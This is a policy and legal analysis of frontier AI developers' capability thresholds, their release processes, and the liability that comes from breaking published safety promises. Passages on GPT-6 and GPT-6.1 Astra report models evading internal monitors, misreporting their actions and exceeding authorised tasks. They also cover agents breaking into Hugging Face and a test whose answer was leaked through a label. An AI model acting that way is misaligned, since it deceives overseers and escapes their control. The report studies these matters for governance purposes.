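# The legal status of AI developers' voluntary capability thresholds

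## How a capability threshold steers a release

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers set safeguards or limits on an AI model's release when the model reaches it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write most of these thresholds themselves and publish them in safety frameworks, which also describe their tests and safeguards. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers a dozen of these frameworks, from companies including Anthropic, Naver and NVIDIA, and lists eight that contain conditions for halting development plans.

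Developers, rather than legislatures or government agencies, set most of these thresholds, and a developer can rewrite its own. The thresholds still affect which models the public can use, and some state laws now penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. A threshold's legal status depends a good deal on how the developer uses it internally.

### From a threat model to a release decision

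A developer starts with a threat model, which describes one specific way an AI model could contribute to severe harm. For instance, a few people with undergraduate training in biology might ask a chatbot for help at each stage of making and spreading a pathogen. The developer's specialists estimate how capable a model would have to be before this became realistic, and record that level as a capability threshold.

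Developers then evaluate the model. Staff and outside testers give it exam questions, laboratory problems or simulated break-ins, and often compare its results with those of human experts. The threshold seldom names a passing score. Anthropic explains in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The threshold is therefore a description in prose, and somebody has to judge whether the evidence fits it, which can be hard. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Developers can also rely partly on comparison with an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes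 that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

The judgement ends in an internal finding that need not be a plain yes or no. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. After more tests, it changed "cannot rule out" to "meets" on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. A developer can act on the weaker finding as a precaution, which matters to anyone who later wants to know exactly when a model crossed a threshold.

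A positive finding calls for safeguards. Some restrict what users can get out of the model. Classifiers, for example, are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. A third group guards against misbehaviour by the model itself, by monitoring it and limiting what it can access.

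The release decision comes last. A developer can deploy a model to everyone, to selected users, only to its own staff, or not at all. Anthropic has also released one model in two forms, giving the public Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards, and trusted partners the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. The decision can also be made in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three (research in sealed-off environments, use by its own employees, and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next.

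OpenAI and Anthropic both leave release decisions to people within their own structures, and neither gives a government official a vote. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation, but management takes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these determinations. At Anthropic, subject experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the company's models, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which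 elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust need to give explicit approval only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk already created by other companies' models.

### The current thresholds of three developers

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open unprecedented new pathways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release.

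The High and Critical levels both apply in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the April 2025 version, reports that a High finding in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, calls for security controls and, before external deployment, safeguards against misuse. In AI self-improvement, a High finding calls for security controls only. The commentary adds that OpenAI had not yet specified the responses to a Critical finding.

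OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human involvement. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a high-level goal. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives this definition and adds that OpenAI's rules require the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The threshold therefore set in advance when development must stop, but left the safeguards to be specified later. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already revising the framework in August 2026, but in late October Help Net Security still explained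 Terra's designation using the April 2025 version.

For each of four thresholds, Anthropic lists in a table the capability or usage, its own plan, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The company expects to carry out its own plan whatever competitors do, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the case of Claude Opus 5.5 below depends on them. Another covers misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and can act independently and deceptively enough to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Because this threshold depends partly on how people use a system, a model could meet it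 without becoming more capable. For this threshold, Anthropic mainly promises to describe the systems' capabilities and tendencies, and its own monitoring, in its Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses this risk through eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

The remaining threshold, automated research and development, is the hardest to define. A model can meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold can also be met by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubled rate, with one year bringing as much progress as two years would at baseline. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, together they give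 a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate then means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold (2 × 9). The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

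In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest release, had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both can be true because the card covers a single model, while the filing covers where the company expects its research to go. That seems right, but it means that a threshold finding may not apply to any particular model whose release could be limited. Anthropic's plan at this level consists mostly of measures that apply to the company itself: ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one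 disinterested outside expert.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 framework update reserves these levels for the threats that warrant the strictest governance and provides for explicit determinations of whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). That version covers misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as machine-learning research and misalignment. On 17 April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these start a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches the critical level. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state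 groups to the second level on a scale by the research organisation RAND.

### Computing power, capability and risk

Statutes often set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than by its capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, commonly by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (chunks of text) in the training data and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations. A computing-power threshold is easy to apply because the calculation involves no judgement about danger. But it is a crude guide to danger, because better methods let a developer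 get more ability from the same computation.

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm. A regulator might tolerate at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model contributes to a thousand deaths. That chance depends on the model's capabilities, but also on how many people would try to misuse it, how strong its safeguards are and how widely it is available. A model can therefore exceed a capability threshold and still pose an acceptable risk, and developers that release such models rely on this possibility. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

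### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as reaching the first of two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2.

CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. It assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the test is whether the model can stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic adopted this wording for CB-2 in May 2026. Until then it had asked whether a model assisted moderately resourced teams with expert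 backing, and it called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by a service that tracks companies' policies.

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model, so its policy called for "ASL-3" protections, named after the AI Safety Levels in earlier versions of the policy. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic deployed for this purpose, with exemptions only for trusted users. They also include testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls. With these protections in place, the policy allowed Anthropic to release the model.

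The CB-2 finding required no further action. If it had been positive, Anthropic planned to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying paths to a novel weapon, and share recommendations for early detection with policymakers. The industry-wide column is much stricter at CB-2. Under it, a developer would need a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, which would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic has not bound itself to that column, so a positive CB-2 finding would have added safeguards without automatically blocking the release.

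### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its framework that December. Anthropic's original policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, dates Google DeepMind's first framework to 17 May 2024.

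A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, and the best-known frameworks rely mainly on capability. The commitments are voluntary and created no regulator or penalty.

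### Statutes, agencies and rules

A statute is a law that a legislature, such as Congress or a state legislature, passes. Statutes usually leave details open, and a government agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Trade Commission fills them in and enforces the result.

An agency can fill in the details by adopting a legislative rule, which creates new duties under power the legislature has given the agency. The rule has the force of law, so the agency can penalise a company for breaking the rule itself. Guidance explains how an agency reads a statute or intends to use its discretion. It lacks the force of law, so to punish someone the agency must show a breach of the statute or of a legislative rule. If Congress gave an agency power over AI releases, a ban on releasing any model that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical would be a legislative rule, while an announcement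 that the agency planned to give such models priority when choosing what to investigate would normally be guidance.

A federal agency must ordinarily put a legislative rule through notice and comment. It publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone may then submit data, views and arguments. The agency considers these comments, responds to the significant ones, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Guidance doesn't require this procedure, and an agency may also skip it for good cause, such as in some emergencies.

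These requirements come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal agencies. The Act defines these as authorities of the United States government, with exceptions that include Congress and the courts. State agencies follow their own states' statutes. Because the Act does not govern private companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can adopt or change a threshold without publishing a proposal or responding to comments. Anthropic has nevertheless set its own procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it in consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect.

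## What it means for a threshold to be binding, and on whom

"Binding" has at least four meanings in discussions of capability thresholds, and a threshold can be binding in one sense but not the others. It can also bind a company without binding its rivals, the government or the courts.

### Four senses of "binding"

A threshold has formal legal force if a legislature enacts it or an agency adopts it as a legislative rule. It then binds every developer it covers, including those that had no part in writing it. An agency must also follow its own rule until it amends or repeals that rule, and courts must apply the rule unless they find it invalid. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 have no such force because no legislature or agency has adopted them.

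A threshold can also be enforceable through some other law. If a developer promises a business customer in a contract that it will follow its safety framework, the customer can sue if the developer breaks that promise. Consumer-protection law punishes companies for misleading the public, and some state laws now penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. In each case the threshold binds only the company that made the promise or published the text. The contract or statute creates the duty, and a court or agency treats the threshold as a fact about what the company said, without having to agree that it is sensible.

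This kind of enforcement depends on which document a law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company described the older Preparedness Framework as including internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anyone trying to enforce one of those practices would probably first have to show that the law also covers the Preparedness Framework.

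Practical compulsion is pressure that leaves a company little choice, whatever the law requires. Governments can apply it with powers they hold for other purposes, such as export control, which the federal government used in a June 2026 directive. Customers can apply it by refusing to buy from a company that breaks its safety promises. An agency with few specialists of its own can also come under practical compulsion, because it may have no threshold to use except a company's. Courts have tests for whether an agency's statement binds in practice, but those tests don't apply to companies.

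Rivals can push a developer toward restraint or away from it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release timelines as both prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's threshold did not bind Anthropic, and Anthropic's decision to continue may have made restraint more expensive for OpenAI.

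In the weakest sense, a binding threshold is a limit that a developer sets for itself and can revoke. Such a limit binds some people inside the company more than others. An OpenAI engineer cannot approve a release alone, and OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to investigate when an employee reports a violation. Management has much more freedom because it makes the final decision. The limit places no duty on other developers, agencies or courts.

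### An argument that thresholds bind in practice

Thresholds without legal force might still bind in practice, meaning that developers treat them as decisive. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Developers restrict releases when a model reaches a threshold.
2. Departing from a published threshold is costly.
3. The developer cannot simply rewrite or reinterpret the threshold in time to avoid it.
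4. Therefore, voluntary thresholds bind in practice the developers that write them.

The argument needs all three premises. A company might restrict a dangerous model for fear of lawsuits even without a threshold, so a restriction alone doesn't show that the threshold had any effect. Serious consequences for departing from a threshold don't make it binding either, because a company that can easily change the text never has to depart from it. Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion covers only a developer's own thresholds, so it gives Google DeepMind no reason to follow OpenAI's.

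### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is probably the best available test of whether developers restrict releases when a model reaches a threshold. On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, it paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with restrictions on the public version. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

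Some of this restraint had another cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It might well have done that without any threshold.

Other measures followed directly from the finding of 7 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring, which it had previously required only for training and evaluations, to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security to work involving Astra, citing the possible Critical finding. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, and it wrote that the higher security standards had caused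 "great cost and delays to frontier research". These measures are good evidence that a threshold finding changes what a developer does.

However, the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI instead continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It designated Astra as Critical four days later.

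On one reading, OpenAI still followed the literal wording of its framework. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "meets", and the company had specified the safeguards by the time it used the stronger word. But on that reading, the instruction to halt never applied to Astra. OpenAI decided both when to make the formal finding and when its safeguards were ready, so it could ensure that the safeguards came first.

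OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though monitoring was one of the safeguards on which the release depended. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI said that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. That may be right, but OpenAI did not need any outsider to agree before releasing Astra.

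### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This restriction was stronger than any it had placed on GPT-6 Astra, but a capability threshold was not the reason. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own testing had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised, without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

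The reasons Jain gave concern the model's conduct, and she mentioned no threshold. A defender of the argument could reply that capability still mattered indirectly. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as against malicious users, and evidence that it reliably follows instructions can be one of those safeguards. Poor alignment results could therefore block a Critical model through the framework. The case shows that OpenAI will hold back a model its safety staff consider unready. It also makes GPT-6 Astra slightly weaker as evidence, because a company that gives up a launch when no threshold requires it might have restricted GPT-6 Astra anyway.

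### What a departure costs

There is little direct evidence about the consequences of breaking a threshold, because developers don't announce when they ignore one. Likely consequences include state penalties, the loss of employees' and customers' trust, and attention from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is already investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices.

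Following a threshold also has drawbacks for the developer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and slow or stop it. Customers who lose a long-running task this way have a reason to prefer a less cautious developer. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks, which suggests either that it expected a departure from the threshold to do it more harm or that it wanted the safeguards for their own sake after the Hugging Face incident, though an outsider can't easily tell which.

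The premise about cost also leaves out that a developer can change an inconvenient threshold instead of breaking it. A change usually attracts less blame than a breach, so the argument works only if changing a threshold is itself slow or expensive.

### Rewriting the text

Anthropic's record counts against that. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the original pledge to pause if safeguards were not ready. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out an automated-research threshold. The company thus dropped the pledge as its models were getting closer to a threshold, and the pledge no longer applied when it announced in November that it had met its automated-research threshold.

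Anthropic's change shows that a developer can remove the most demanding consequence of a threshold before it takes effect. It doesn't prove that Anthropic escaped a pause, because the company might have had the safeguards ready and been able to keep its old promise without stopping. Anthropic's amendment procedure, which requires board approval but no advance notice to the public, slows such changes only a little.

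OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2025 the company wrote in the Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical, but it did not manage to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way because models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that dated mostly from 2023. Two weeks later the old definition of Critical was still in place, and OpenAI applied it word for word when it assessed Astra.

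### Adjusting safeguards when a rival ships

A developer can also keep a threshold but change the requirements it triggers. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision when it appeared.

The full clause is narrower than the short version. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a model. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. These are real limits, and lowering safeguards without a public statement would breach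 the framework. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and staying more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

Rivals' releases can also influence OpenAI less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards suffice, OpenAI has it consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This is part of the ordinary review, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly each time it affects the result. In its September announcement, OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its safeguards and did not invoke the adjustment clause.

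### Control over measurement

A developer also decides what counts as reaching its own threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability level. Its framework bases the final finding on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its tests for the Critical level in biology. It kept one test and added three that use unpublished laboratory data. In one new test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein will affect its function. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 0.60, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. The company called the choice of threshold difficult and expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns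 more.

OpenAI also retired two older tests, for sensible reasons. In one, the model had to pick out the protein that would bind to a target from five candidates, without being told how many were correct. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that there was only one correct answer, because a label in the test's software contained the phrase "single_true". The other test compared the model's DNA designs with another computer model's predictions rather than with laboratory results. Astra scored 0% on the protein test, where the threshold was 30%, and about 11% on the DNA test, where it was 90%. It also scored below the thresholds on all the tests that OpenAI kept or added, so changing the tests did not change the finding.

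The example shows that OpenAI can change the tests, the scores that count and the weight of each result without changing the wording of the published threshold, though it does not show manipulation. Anthropic can also change the wording of its thresholds. Its "clarification" of CB-2 came four months before it found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not meet that threshold.

Outside testers limit this freedom to some extent. The research organisation SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities before release, and Irregular took part in the cybersecurity assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. An outside assessor can make it embarrassing for OpenAI to reinterpret a threshold for its own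 convenience, but OpenAI still decides whether the threshold has been met.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a threshold can constrain a developer for a few weeks, while the developer is testing a particular model and has no time to rewrite the framework. The threshold constrains the developer much less between generations of models, when the developer has months to revise the framework. Even during those few weeks, how strict the threshold is depends on the developer's judgement about tests and safeguards.

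### Why developers want this freedom

Developers have a serious case for keeping their thresholds revisable, because they write them before the models exist and can get them wrong. OpenAI published its first framework well before its models came close to the abilities it described. Tests can also become unreliable over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had benefited from seeing old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that. A company that could not replace such a test would be relying on a misleading score.

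Competition gives developers another reason not to bind themselves. OpenAI argues that its own restraint can do less to reduce the total risk if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards. This may also explain why Anthropic does not bind itself to its recommendations for the whole industry. Strict safeguards can also keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems, while attackers turn to another company's model.

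The need for better tests justifies changing a test, but not dropping a threshold's consequences as a model approaches it. The argument from competition is stronger, though it depends on what rivals do, and a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of that. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its call of 30 November, proposed that leading developers agree on common thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, so that cautious companies don't end up at a commercial disadvantage. Such an agreement would try to bind competitors, which a single company's framework does not do.

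### The White House Accord

The federal government has already brokered a joint commitment, though a looser one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on controls for advanced AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. They also agreed to have an independent auditor assess the controls and an independent board committee oversee the process. None of these commitments sets a level of ability at which a company must stop a release, so the Accord contains no capability threshold.

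The Accord has no formal legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". That phrase doesn't fit neatly into any of the four senses. A moral obligation gives a company a reason to keep its word, but no court or agency can enforce it as such. It may still add to practical compulsion, since breaking a public promise to a president is awkward for a company that needs his administration's goodwill. The FTC chairman, who opened the investigation into AI companies, also helps lead the administration's AI task force.

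On 3 December the signatories met members of that task force and set dates. According to the White House's statement, as reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" convene by 31 January to review compliance.

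The dates make the Accord harder to dismiss as mere self-restraint. No signatory can rewrite a joint text on its own the way OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and journalists can check whether a company has hired an auditor much more easily than whether a model is Critical. But the companies will help write the minimum standards and could make them weak. The law may even discourage them from writing strict ones together. Crowell & Moring warn that the companies' regular meetings to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Developers that did not sign have no obligations under the Accord. A signatory without an auditor on 1 January 2027 will have visibly missed a deadline, but the Accord sets no penalty for that.

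## Legal duties that arise from publishing a threshold

A developer that does not keep to its own published threshold can face claims under the same deception, securities, contract and negligence law that covers other companies, even where no AI statute applies. These bodies of law protect different people, so the same broken promise can give one person a strong claim and another none. California's AI statute separately bans certain false statements.

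Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes a framework containing this promise: "We will not release a model that reaches our High level in cybersecurity unless classifiers block requests for working attacks." In March, its safety committee finds that a new model has reached the High level. The classifiers aren't ready and a rival is about to launch, so in April Larkfield releases the model without them to paying customers. It leaves the framework on its website and doesn't mention the missing classifiers. In May, a customer uses the model to attack a hospital that has no dealings with Larkfield, and the hospital loses $20 million.

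### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

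The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency's warning that companies selling access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". A promise in a safety framework could therefore count as such a commitment even if it never appeared in an advertisement.

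Qualified wording gives a company only limited protection. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argues that the FTC judges a statement by the overall message an ordinary consumer would take from it, not by how a contracts lawyer would read it. The article concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested this approach less often than the number of cases suggests.

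Larkfield's promise was specific, and a customer who read it in April would have expected a High model to come with classifiers. The FTC might have more trouble showing that the promise was material, because most chatbot users never read safety frameworks and some customers may prefer a model with fewer restrictions. A bank worried about misuse by its own staff would be more likely to have chosen Larkfield because of the promise. The FTC also usually presumes that an express claim is material.

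Larkfield could have avoided misleading new customers by changing the framework before the release and announcing the change. Existing customers are a harder case. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, an educational company, of changing its privacy policy and then renting out data it had collected under the old one. A change to a safety framework that applies only to future models seems easier to defend, because Larkfield's customers can usually cancel, whereas Gateway's had already handed over their data.

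The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order telling the company to stop, then seek civil penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The hospital could recover nothing under section 5, because private parties cannot sue under it.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation

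On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. In these demands, each more than 50 pages long, the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

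None of these reports mentions capability thresholds. The FTC could use the documents to compare what a developer promised about safeguards with what it did, and safety frameworks would be an obvious place to look for those promises. The FTC had earlier asked OpenAI for everything it had told the public about its products' limitations and risks (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*). But the agency may care more about the incidents themselves. It could also bring an unfairness case, which does not require a promise. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

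The FTC's recent policy suggests that it would prefer cases about concrete misrepresentations. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a shift toward such cases and away from theories that treat AI tools themselves as the problem. A broken promise about a named safeguard would fit that approach. In July the FTC also proposed a policy statement on deception by AI companies, but it concerns developers that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. The International Center for Law & Economics objected in its comments that liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise, and that the major developers' statements might not support the FTC's theory. That objection would be weak in a case against Larkfield, which made an explicit promise.

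### State consumer-protection suits

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

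The alleged assurances concern how OpenAI supervised its tests, so the case can succeed without a ruling on any capability threshold. The case still matters for thresholds because a court may have to decide whether general assurances about safety are specific enough to mislead the public. The nuisance claim depends on the danger OpenAI allegedly created, regardless of what it promised.

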